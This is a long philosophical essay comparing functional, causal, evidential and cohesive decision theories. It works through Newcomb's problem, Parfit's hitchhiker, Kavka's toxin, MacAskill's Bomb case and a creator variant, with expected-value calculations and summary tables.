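The supposition itself raises a more technical difficulty. What a fixed procedure returns for a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so to suppose that it returned something else is to suppose a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that if this holds here too, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, Box B would be empty, contain a million, and contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard the gap as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture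 is true, whereas an FDT agent can be almost certain of its answer while it is still comparing the alternatives.

*On Functional Decision Theory* suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act. The agent can suppose this without assuming anything mathematically impossible.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham's cohesive decision theory does without impossible suppositions. A strategy, in Meacham's sense, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. Its value is

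CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where iu(w) is the value of a possible world w by the agent's initial preferences, and ic(w : S) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows S. The agent should perform whichever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do at the start if it could have. It doesn't need to have made a plan, or to have unusual willpower.

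People often object to Meacham that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current beliefs, not its initial ones. The reply is that an agent following a strategy does respond to what it learns, because the strategy assigns different acts to agents with different beliefs. If "reasonable" means maximising expected value by current beliefs, people who make this objection are assuming that the standard theory is right.

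Meacham stops short of endorsing the theory, partly because of its advice to an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere in a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. According to the theory, she should go because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink once she is there.

The answer can depend on what "initial" means. If an agent has known for as long as it has existed that Box B is full, its actual first beliefs give it no reason to adopt a one-boxing strategy. Meacham prefers to use the beliefs the agent ought to have had with no evidence at all, because its actual first beliefs seem an arbitrary standard.

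The formula can also be read evidentially or causally, depending on how the agent supposes that it follows S. The evidential reading favours one-boxing when the agent sees that Box B is full. On the causal reading, the answer depends on when the predictor acted. If the predictor examined the agent during its lifetime, an early commitment could have caused the predictor to fill Box B. If the predictor filled the box before the agent's birth, no commitment could have affected it, and the agent should take both boxes. FDT favours one-boxing in either case, because it requires only that the prediction and the choice depend on the same procedure.

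### What each theory changes and what it holds fixed

MacDermott and colleagues compare these theories with mechanised causal graphs, in which each event appears together with the mechanism that produces it. For the agent, this means one node for the decision and another for the decision rule behind it. A simplified version of their graph for the transparent problem has these arrows:

- decision rule → prediction
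- decision rule → decision
- prediction → decision
- prediction → payoff
- decision → payoff

The graph has an arrow from the prediction to the decision because the agent sees inside the box. Without that arrow, it would be the graph of the hidden version.

An EDT agent treats its decision as evidence. In the hidden version, the decision is evidence about the agent's decision rule, and so about the prediction and the payoff. In the transparent version, the agent already knows the prediction, so the decision gives no further evidence about it, and the agent considers only the decision's direct effect on the payoff.

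A CDT agent imagines setting the decision from outside, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. The decision is then no evidence about the prediction in either version. An FDT agent instead imagines setting the rule, and doesn't treat what it has seen as given. Arrows run from the rule to both the prediction and the decision, so changing the rule can change both.

MacDermott and colleagues separate two choices built into FDT. FDT selects a rule without updating on the observation, and it counts logical dependence as a kind of causation, so that changing the rule in one copy of a program changes it in every copy. Different combinations of these choices give six theories. The last column of the table covers a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with identical source code.

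| Theory | Hidden version | Transparent version | Dilemma against an identical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

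In the transparent version, the three theories that update take both boxes and the three that don't update take only one, so FDT's agent leaves the $1,000 because it doesn't update, not because of FDT's special notion of dependence. That notion matters in the dilemma, where a CDT agent that selects its own rule still can't physically influence the other program. The verdict for CDT without updating also relies on the causal arrow from the rule to the prediction. If the predictor had acted before the agent existed, changing the agent's rule would come too late to physically affect the prediction, as in Meacham's causal reading.

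The theories also differ in what an agent must know to apply them. EDT requires only observations of how similar agents fared. A randomised trial could in principle provide what CDT requires, if the predictor couldn't foresee who would be assigned which act. FDT requires knowing what depends logically on a decision rule, and nobody has yet described an experiment that would reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues suggest EDT without updating as a substitute for FDT, because it needs only observational data and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion.

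### Parfit's hitchhiker and Kavka's toxin

Leaving $1,000 behind seems less strange in a story from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy.

Once in the city, a CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. To an EDT agent, learning that it had paid would be bad news. If they foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares, who value survival at $1,000,000, argue that paying in the city is equivalent to one-boxing after seeing that Box B is full.

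If death counts as zero, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 lower than its equivalent for the boxes, because every outcome in the desert story is worth $1,000 less than the matching outcome there.

Many people would still pay the driver in the hitchhiker's story but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the most vivid image in Newcomb's problem is the money left behind in the second box, while in the hitchhiker's story it is death in the desert. They add that cheating a rescuer may feel like betrayal, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

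The feeling of betrayal may be more than framing, though. If someone minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000, CDT also recommends that they pay. *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly says of cooperation in general that a good way to design a successful agent for a world like ours would be to build a CDT agent that cares about others, though this agent would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor. The story supports one-boxing only if the hitchhiker feels no gratitude or obligation, and it is much less obvious that such a hitchhiker should pay.

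In Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, which Burgess compared to Newcomb's problem, a billionaire pays a million dollars in the morning to anyone who intended at midnight to drink a toxin that afternoon. By the afternoon, drinking it is a pure loss, just as leaving $1,000 in Box A is when the million is already visible.

The billionaire, however, pays for an intention, while Newcomb's predictor acts on a forecast of what the agent will do. Someone who sincerely intended to drink and then unexpectedly changed their mind would keep the million and stay well. The difficulty is forming the intention. Kavka thought that people can't intend to do something just because the intention would be useful. He thought they need a reason to do the thing itself, so a person who expects to have no reason to drink in the afternoon can't intend to drink.

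A policy-based theorist can say there is a reason to drink the toxin, since drinking is part of the only policy that gets a clear-headed person the money. The puzzle is harder than it looks for a CDT agent, because Kavka's rules forbid side bets, hired enforcers and other ways of forcing oneself to drink.

### Binding oneself and choosing unbound

Arguments about these cases often conflate three claims: that it pays to be disposed to one-box, that it is rational to bind oneself to one-boxing, and that it is rational to one-box when nothing binds the agent.

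Whether a disposition to one-box pays depends on which predictors the agent will meet. Schwarz describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the closed box only for people it expects to two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this game, including committed one-boxers, but the one-boxers will usually get $1,000 and the two-boxers $1,001,000. If the predictors in both games are perfect, one-boxers get $999,000 more than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem and $1,000,000 less in Newcomb's Revenge. The one-boxing disposition therefore pays on average only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to face the original problem.

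A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that the original problem is far more common in practice, because people constantly offer or withhold trust based on how they judge someone's character, while vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, but Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may not be.

An agent that knows it will face the transparent version does better if it is disposed to one-box on seeing a full Box B, which raises the question of whether it should bind itself to do so. Binding means having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a chosen plan. Meacham distinguishes this from willpower, which wouldn't help a CDT agent, since firmly carrying out the plans CDT recommends would lead to the same outcome it gets now. The table shows when each agent would accept a free chance to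 bind itself to one-boxing on a full Box B, if the predictor foresees such commitments as well as it foresees choices.

| When the chance comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines the agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| After the predictor fills the boxes, before the agent looks | Refuses | Accepts |
| After the agent sees Box B full | Refuses | Refuses |

At the earliest stage, either agent would pay up to $979,010 for the chance to bind itself. After the predictor has finished, binding can no longer affect what the predictor does, but it would still be evidence that the predictor had filled Box B, so the EDT agent still accepts. Once the agent has seen the money, binding would do nothing but cost it $1,000. An agent that follows FDT never needs to bind itself.

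Schwarz grants, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent that knew it would face the problem would bind itself in advance to taking one box. Schwarz denies that the agent will later decide to take one box, because it has turned its later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. An agent that hasn't bound itself still has a decision to make, and it gets an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes.

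Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation, arguing that if it is rational to commit oneself to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Committing takes foresight and may cost money, while an agent that acts as though it had committed itself gets the same result without either. They also think it counts against CDT that its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind whenever they can. Some causal theorists, including Burgess and James Joyce, accept that consequence and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time.

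A good reason to bind yourself to an act in advance doesn't by itself show that you should choose that act when you aren't bound. An army may burn the bridges behind it so that the enemy will believe it can't retreat. This can be worth doing because the army would otherwise have good reason to retreat. It doesn't follow that an army whose bridges are still standing should refuse to retreat when retreat would save it.

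Meacham has a better argument, aimed at a defence of the standard theories by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. They hold that if agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves, their decision theory isn't to blame. Meacham answers that a game in which agents can bind themselves is a different game, so a theory's results there don't excuse its results in this one. The excuse would work if every theory led agents who can't bind themselves to the same bad result, but cohesive decision theory doesn't. Meacham's reply defeats the excuse, but a two-boxer can still deny that there is anything to excuse, because an agent that finds Box B empty and takes both boxes has chosen the best available option.

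*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* concedes more to Schwarz. It treats one-boxing by an unbound agent as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory that leads to the same recommendations. This fits the hitchhiker well, since the person in the city made a promise in the desert and is alive because of it. It fits less well if the agent first hears of Newcomb's game when it enters the room, because it would then have to give up $1,000 for a plan it would have made but never did.

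## Is it rational to follow a good policy into a certain loss?

An agent that sees the million and leaves $1,000 behind still gets the million. In other cases, the same reasoning leads to far greater losses. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent that follows FDT burns to death when it could have paid $100 to live.

### Bomb

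The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if the agent takes it, it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to find out which box it would take, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. It is the last person in the universe and no predictor will ever study it again, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later game.

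CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because the agent evaluates each box by supposing that its decision procedure selects that box. If the procedure selects Left, then the simulation also selected Left, the predictor almost certainly planted no bomb, and the agent pays nothing. Let D be the sum of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. Then

expected cost of a policy of taking Left = 10⁻²⁴ × D

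expected cost of a policy of taking Right = $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

MacAskill objects that following a policy into a certain loss violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. Some people hold that nobody should ever be certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent's evidence has a probability of 1 for that agent, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

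Guaranteed Payoffs also requires a selfish agent to take both boxes when it sees the million, and to refuse to pay Parfit's driver once it is safely in the city. Several people who replied to MacAskill rejected the principle for this reason. One of them, Vaniver, added a bet on a fair coin that works like counterfactual mugging, where the agent can win $2 or lose $1. An agent that follows the principle will keep its dollar when it loses, so the predictor won't pay it when it wins. These cases show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, but two-boxers already accept that.

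Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted a similar loss before MacAskill wrote. In one of their cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of paying. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after it receives a blackmail letter and knows that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. If that error rate were above 0.1 percent, the agent would pay.

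### Is the loss just bad luck?

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that Left is correct. Out of a trillion trillion agents with this policy, only about one will find a bomb, and the rest will each save $100. Vaniver compares MacAskill's objection to calling the victims of a plane crash foolish for having boarded. In another reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski compares it to losing a bet at excellent odds and then complaining that the bet was irrational.

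These comparisons support the policy, but they don't settle what the agent should do once it has seen the bomb. The passengers boarded before anyone knew the plane would crash. The agent in Bomb is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that this flight will crash and boards anyway, because flying is usually safe. Even this comparison is inexact, because a rule of staying off doomed planes doesn't affect a traveller's other flights, whereas a rule of avoiding visible bombs costs the agent $100 in almost every game.

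Demski also argues that a decision problem should include some account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by its expected value over everything that could have happened. If MacAskill had said only that Left kills and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. But he included a predictor and her error rate, and so described many other games in which the policy of taking Left does well.

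MacAskill finds it implausible to judge a choice by the agent's earlier beliefs. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since discovered that they prefer hummus. By their earlier beliefs, avocado would be better, but they should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to eat whichever they turned out to like. This works for sandwiches because the hummus doesn't depend on what the person would have done if they had preferred avocado. The disagreement remains for Bomb, where the predictor creates that kind of dependence.

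Some defenders go further and say that an agent with this policy is hardly ever in the situation MacAskill describes, so its choice there shouldn't count for much. If the predictor were infallible, an agent that takes Left could never read a true note about a bomb. But MacAskill gave the predictor an error rate so that such an agent could, and he asks what it should do then.

Another respondent thinks the extreme numbers distort people's judgement, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1 percent of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, compared with $100 for taking Right. An FDT agent that sees the fine waiting in Left will still take Left and pay $1,000 instead of $100. Losing $1,000 is less horrifying than burning to death, but the choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly.

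The extreme numbers make Bomb a poor guide to what an FDT agent would do in practice. Suppose D is $10 million and the agent assigns probability q to the predictor being a fraud who puts a bomb in Left regardless of the prediction. A policy of taking Left then costs about q × $10 million, which exceeds the $100 cost of taking Right if q is above 1 in 100,000. An FDT agent with more doubt than that about the dead predictor's methods would take Right.

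The appeal to rarity doesn't help with a case from the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world is put into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes only those it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit, and it is right 99.9 percent of the time. If being awake is worth more to the agent than a leg, FDT recommends the amputation. Almost every FDT agent that wakes up will lose a leg, so a defender can't dismiss the loss as rare and has to say that waking up is worth losing a leg, even though by then the agent has already been awake for thirty years.

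### What did the predictor's simulation see?

MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb or a note. This detail can change FDT's recommendation, because FDT selects an output for a particular input, and the note is part of the input.

| What the predictor forecast | Can the agent's response to the note affect whether there is a bomb? | What FDT recommends on reading the note |
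|---|---|---|
| What the agent would do if there were no note | No | Right |
| What the agent would do on reading that Left contains a bomb | Yes | Left |

If the predictor considered only what the agent would do without a note, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb. An agent with this policy saves $100 in almost every game, and in the rare game with a bomb it pays $100 and lives. FDT then recommends Right when the note reports a bomb, as CDT and EDT do, and MacAskill's verdict about FDT is wrong. But a critic can stipulate that the predictor forecast the response to the note, and then FDT recommends Left despite the reported bomb.

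A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) tries to show that the note changes the recommendation more generally. The agent may find no note, a note that says "Left" or a note that says "Right", and can take Left or Right in each case, so there are eight possible policies instead of two. One of these policies is to do the opposite of whatever a note says. A predictor who often left truthful notes would often be wrong about an agent with that policy, so to be as accurate as MacAskill says, she must almost never leave one. The commenter concludes that an agent who finds a note reporting a bomb should take Right.

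But the rarity of notes doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose a note appears with probability n, and the predictor forecasts responses to notes as accurately as she forecasts everything else. Then a policy of taking Left after reading a note adds n × 10⁻²⁴ × D to the expected cost, and a policy of taking Right adds n × $100. The n cancels when we compare them, so Left is still better whenever D is below $10²⁶. To get a different answer, the commenter would have to assume the forecast doesn't depend on how the agent responds to notes, or the predictor is much less accurate when she leaves one.

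The 2025 post defends Left differently, by arguing that the agent might be the simulation and so can't know it will burn.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) accepts that the agent may really burn, and compares the predictor to a ransomware gang. The gang encrypts a company's data and demands $100 for its return. Attacking a company that refuses to pay is costly for the gang, so it attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company with a policy of never paying is almost always left alone, but if the gang attacks it by mistake, the company loses its data. The post sums up the disagreement as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" settles who is right.

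The comparison makes the policy easier to understand, but game theory doesn't clearly favour it. A common requirement, subgame perfection, is that each of a player's choices should be the best one available when it is made. By that standard, a company that has already lost access to its data should pay. Demski says that updateless theories drop this requirement, so the dispute over Bomb is partly about whether to keep it. Real companies also refuse to pay to discourage later attacks, a motive that MacAskill's story removes.

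### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT is the better theory because its followers achieve more utility, but whether they do depends on which agents we compare.

| | Agents who see the same thing | All agents who enter the game |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent version, accuracy 0.99 | If Box B is full, two-boxers get $1,000 more | Those who one-box on seeing a full box average $979,010 more |
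| Bomb, if the predictor forecasts the response to the note | If there is a bomb, those who take Right pay $100 and live, and those who take Left die | Those who take Right always pay $100, and those who take Left pay nothing but die once in 10²⁴ games |

CDT agents do better in the middle column and FDT agents in the last one. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the last column as the viewpoint of an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. The engineer should care which situations the agent's dispositions will lead it into. An agent that already faces a blackmailer can no longer avoid that situation, and it will do much better from then on if it follows CDT.

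MacAskill makes a related distinction between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks about nothing else will lose to one who follows rules of thumb about queens and rooks. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that FDT is a good procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are meant as standards for acts. A causal theorist can apply CDT to both acts and procedures, and conclude that it can be right to become the sort of person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, because other people notice and respond, but still right to defect in a particular one. Demski thinks separating standards from procedures only strengthens the complaint that CDT, unlike FDT, often advises its followers to stop using it for later choices.

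Even from the engineer's viewpoint, the best policy depends on the predictor. Sjölander makes this precise for the hidden version by considering theories that lead their followers to two-box with some probability p. Let q(p) be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing from such an agent. With the standard prizes, the agent's average payoff is

$1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p))

If q always rises less than a thousandth as fast as p, agents that always take both boxes do best. For example, q doesn't change with p if the predictor looks only at birthplace. If q always rises faster than that threshold, agents that always take one box do best. If q rises more slowly than the threshold for some values of p and faster for others, the best policy may be a mixture. Suppose that q(p) = p², so the predictor mostly overlooks a slight tendency to two-box. The best agent then takes both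 boxes once in 2,000 games, and averages 25 cents more per game than an agent that always one-boxes.

### Newcomb's Revenge and fair problems

A demon could also reward two-boxers directly. In Schwarz's game Newcomb's Revenge, the closed box is full only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem, so committed one-boxers do worse.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that someone could set up a game like this, and that no theory does best in every game. Their claim is about "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in the problem at hand. This excludes Newcomb's Revenge, where the money depends on what the agent would do in another game. It also excludes Bentham's Bulldog's examples of a hypothetical government that tortures FDT agents and of philosophers who already tease them.

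Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge seem to differ in a relevant way, although Schwarz disagrees because both demons give a million dollars to people with a disposition they like. Newcomb's predictor responds to a forecast of the choice the agent is about to make, so the agent can qualify for the million by being someone who makes that choice. In Newcomb's Revenge, no choice the agent could make in front of the boxes would have qualified it for the million.

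But the distinction is harder to apply when the agent sees the boxes. In the transparent version, an agent finds Box B empty because of what the predictor thought it would do if the box were full, which is a situation it isn't in. To count this as fair, Yudkowsky and Soares have to treat seeing a full box and an empty one as parts of a single problem. A causal theorist may treat them as two problems, and then the transparent version is unfair for the same reason as Newcomb's Revenge. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't use the restriction to show that policies are the right thing to judge, because applying it to this case already assumes that they are.

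*On Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar complaint about the word "depends". A causal theorist will say that even the hidden version is unfair, because the outcome depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. An evidentialist will read "depends" in terms of evidence and find fair problems in which EDT does better than FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. This seems unfair to that agent, but they don't know a principled way to construct the corresponding game for a CDT agent.

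A policy-based agent could also plan for Newcomb's Revenge. Its answer to the original problem affects its winnings in both games, so if it thought it was more likely to meet the vengeful demon, it should plan to two-box in the original. This keeps the agent from losing on average, but its choice in Newcomb's problem would then depend on how common vengeful demons are. Schwarz has another case, about a son whose father followed FDT, in which he thinks FDT agents lead worse lives.

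### Supposing something mathematically false

All these recommendations require supposing that the agent's procedure gives an output it doesn't actually give. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider letting the agent ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. But the predictor studied the procedure the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that procedure giving a different output.

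*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows how unclear such suppositions are, using the false claim that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Addition might have an exception for this pair of numbers, "1048" might refer to some other number, or the figures to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16. Or we might subtract the same amounts from both sides and conclude that zero is not equal to zero. Each reading changes different things elsewhere in arithmetic. Similarly, if FDT recommended two-boxing, it might have an exception for this problem or be a different procedure, and the predictor might respond differently in each case.

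*On Functional Decision Theory* asks whether an agent that imagines FDT answering one problem differently may hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed. If it may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. The agent also presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while imagining the different answer. Those axioms can imply that FDT does not give that answer, which makes the agent's probabilities inconsistent, so the usual theorems that justify maximising expected value may not apply.

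*Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests discarding any supposition that allows a proof of 0 = 1. If FDT recommends one-boxing, the supposition that it recommends two-boxing would be discarded, and one-boxing would remain. Nobody has a general method for doing this. Even if someone did, it would only identify what a procedure recommends, without showing that the recommendation is good. A procedure that recommended two-boxing would pass the same test, because the test would discard one-boxing before anyone had evaluated it.

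Bentham's Bulldog argues that the gap leaves FDT with almost no content. A predictor hardly ever runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure, so FDT needs a way to determine whether a similar procedure would also have given a different answer if the agent's had. The obvious way is to use correlations and ask what the agent would expect to find if it learned that its procedure selects one-boxing. But this turns FDT into EDT without updating, the substitute that MacDermott and colleagues suggested. FDT would then recommend one-boxing when the predictor merely checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, and abstaining in the smoking lesion case. FDT's defenders reject both recommendations.

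Demski agrees that the problem is serious, but thinks other theories will face it too if an agent can deduce its own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible when it supposes that its body does one thing while its decision procedure outputs another. *On Functional Decision Theory* denies this, arguing that when a causal theorist imagines someone taking one box, the person's decision procedure in that imagined situation also selects one box.

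### How similar must the predictor be?

MacAskill raises a related problem about predictors that don't run anything like the agent's procedure. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box, and the predictor looks only at nationality. FDT then recommends two-boxing. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts this, since an agent's choice doesn't change their nationality. MacAskill thinks this result undermines the motivation for FDT, because people who favour one-boxing don't usually ask how the predictor works.

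He then imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical cause, such as a lesion, gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Neal describes a similar series of cases from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem. He holds that CDT gives the right answer at every step, and asks anyone who disagrees to say where it first goes wrong.

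Vaniver replies that choices often switch suddenly. As one hotel gradually raises its price, a traveller should at some point move to the cheaper one. But at that point the two hotels are about equally good, so it hardly matters which the traveller picks. If dependence on a procedure is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.99 would jump from −$1,000 to $979,000 in a single step, so the hotel comparison works only if dependence can come in degrees.

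*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers a version in which something like this is possible. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends, and then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision-making closely enough for it to exploit the match. It weights each match by the probability that it is real. Suppose that the agent would otherwise give Box B an even chance of being full, and let m be the probability that the predictor's process matches its own. One-boxing is then worth

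m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $500,000

and taking both boxes, the starting point, is worth $501,000. The agent switches to one box when m rises above 0.002, and near that point the two choices are worth almost the same.

This version also deals with MacAskill's worry that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. Whether it computes the same thing seems to depend on what the sign means to its users. The pragmatic agent needs only a reliable way to translate one display into the other, but it still has to judge case by case which matches are real and assume that its own choice determines what the matching process does. The approach uses practical judgement in place of a definition, which may be good enough for engineering but leaves open the philosophical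 question of what makes the judgement correct.

### Keeping a commitment

Left is also easier to accept if it isn't described as a rational choice. On the commitment reading, in which an unbound one-boxer cooperates with its past self, FDT describes which plans an agent would have done well to bind itself to, and is not a rival to CDT. The agent resolves, as early as it can, to act on all such plans, including those for situations it has never thought about. If it later finds the bomb, it may agree that Right would be better for it and still take Left, as someone might keep a terrible promise.

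This avoids the claim that burning to death is the best choice available, and it gives CDT agents a reason to adopt many of FDT's policies. But by CDT's standard, a resolution is useful only if it can influence a prediction. If the dead predictor in Bomb examined the agent before she made her resolution, it couldn't affect where the predictor put the bomb. The agent would then burn for a commitment that never had a chance of saving her $100. FDT doesn't have this requirement, so the two theories can disagree about predictions made before the agent committed herself.

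Even if the resolution came first, Schwarz's distinction between binding and deciding still applies. If the resolution binds the agent, the agent takes Left without making a decision, so there is no choice to criticise. If the agent can still take Right, it needs a reason to keep a commitment that can no longer benefit it. Loyalty to its past self could be a reason if it values that loyalty more than its life. MacAskill's agent could have such values, but then Left would not be the worse outcome by its own standards, and Bomb would not be a case of accepting a certain loss.

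## What if the agent exists only because its creator expected it to one-box?

In the transparent version, the predictor decides how much money an agent will see. A creator with the same skill could use its prediction to decide whether to create the agent. The pseudonymous writer HonoreDB describes such a creator in *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011). Omega, whose word the agent can trust, offers two boxes that hold $100 each. The agent may take both or only Box B, and the choice has no other consequences. Before the agent chooses, Omega explains where the agent came from.

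The agent's maker was a god called Prometheus, who had a large set of blueprints for possible human embryos. For each blueprint, he guessed what the resulting person would do in exactly this situation. If he expected the person to take only Box B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman, but if he expected them to take both boxes, he filed the blueprint away. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

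There is no million in this game. A one-boxer gives up $100, and all it could get in return is its own existence.

### What one-boxing is worth

An agent that hears this story already exists. Taking both boxes brings $200 and taking one brings $100. Under CDT, the agent should take both, because nothing it does now can affect what Prometheus did before its birth. It should also take both under EDT, because it already knows that Prometheus expected it to one-box, so its choice is no further evidence about him.

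Policy-based theories go by what each policy was worth before Prometheus looked at the blueprint. Suppose that he creates a one-boxer with probability 0.95 and a two-boxer with probability 0.05. Let V be what existing is worth to the agent in dollars, leaving aside the money in the boxes, and let never existing count as zero. Then

value of one-boxing = 0.95 × (V + $100)

value of two-boxing = 0.05 × (V + $200)

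One-boxing is better when 0.95V + 95 > 0.05V + 10, which holds when V is above about −$94. For an agent that values its life at $1 million, one-boxing is worth $950,095 and two-boxing is worth $50,010. Even if V is zero, one-boxing is worth $95 and two-boxing $10, because an agent that never exists can't collect any money.

For any accuracy R above one half, one-boxing is the better policy when

V > (200 − 300R) / (2R − 1)

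| Accuracy of Prometheus's guesses | One-boxing is the better policy if V is above |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2,350 |
| 0.60 | $100 |
| 0.95 | −$94 |
| 0.99 | −$99 |

Most people value their lives at far more than $2,350, so by this reasoning they should leave $100 behind even if Prometheus predicts only slightly better than chance.

Not every policy-based theory yields this result. On the causal reading of Meacham's theory, the agent should take both boxes, because Prometheus decided before the agent was born. The calculation applies to FDT only if Prometheus works out from the blueprint how the person will decide. One commenter on the essay points out that if he relies only on hard-wired traits such as genes, an FDT agent takes both boxes for the same reason it smokes in the smoking lesion case.

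Anyone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers end up richer has no such reason in this game, where two-boxers end up richer. If half of 1,000 blueprints are for one-boxers, Prometheus creates 475 one-boxers, who leave with $100 each, and 25 two-boxers, who leave with $200 each. Aris Katsaris, another commenter, concludes that the two-boxers are the winners, though there are fewer of them. The one-boxers were more likely to be created, since 95 percent of their blueprints became people, compared with 5 percent of the two-boxers'. Nobody playing the game can observe this difference, and it is an advantage only if coming into existence is a gain.

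### May the agent take its existence as given?

Many of HonoreDB's readers thought the puzzle was easy. They reasoned that Prometheus created only people he expected to one-box, so he must have expected the agent to one-box. If the agent took both boxes, his prediction would be wrong, but the agent would still exist.

One commenter argued that an agent shouldn't conclude from its existence that Prometheus expected it to one-box. An agent can't observe its own non-existence, so no version of it could draw the opposite conclusion, and such updates "can't possibly make sense in aggregate". The commenter therefore treated Prometheus's opinion as an open question. If the agent takes both boxes, Prometheus probably didn't create it.

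The reply was that the agent is updating on a trustworthy report about itself, not on its existence. Omega could have reported something else, for instance that Prometheus preferred two-boxers. The first commenter answered that Omega could still never have told the agent that Prometheus hadn't created it.

The same 1,000 blueprints make the worry about aggregates precise. Prometheus expects one-boxing from 500 of them, so before he looks at a given blueprint, there is a 50 percent chance that he will approve it. Normally, evidence that raises such a probability for some people lowers it for others, and the changes balance out. Here the probability rises to 100 percent for all 500 people Prometheus creates and falls for nobody, because the other 500 blueprints never become people who could revise their beliefs.

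But all 500 people are right about him. A patient who wakes up after a dangerous operation should conclude that she survived, even though she could not have woken up if it had killed her. The imbalance arises because only some of the possible people exist to form beliefs, and it doesn't make those beliefs mistaken.

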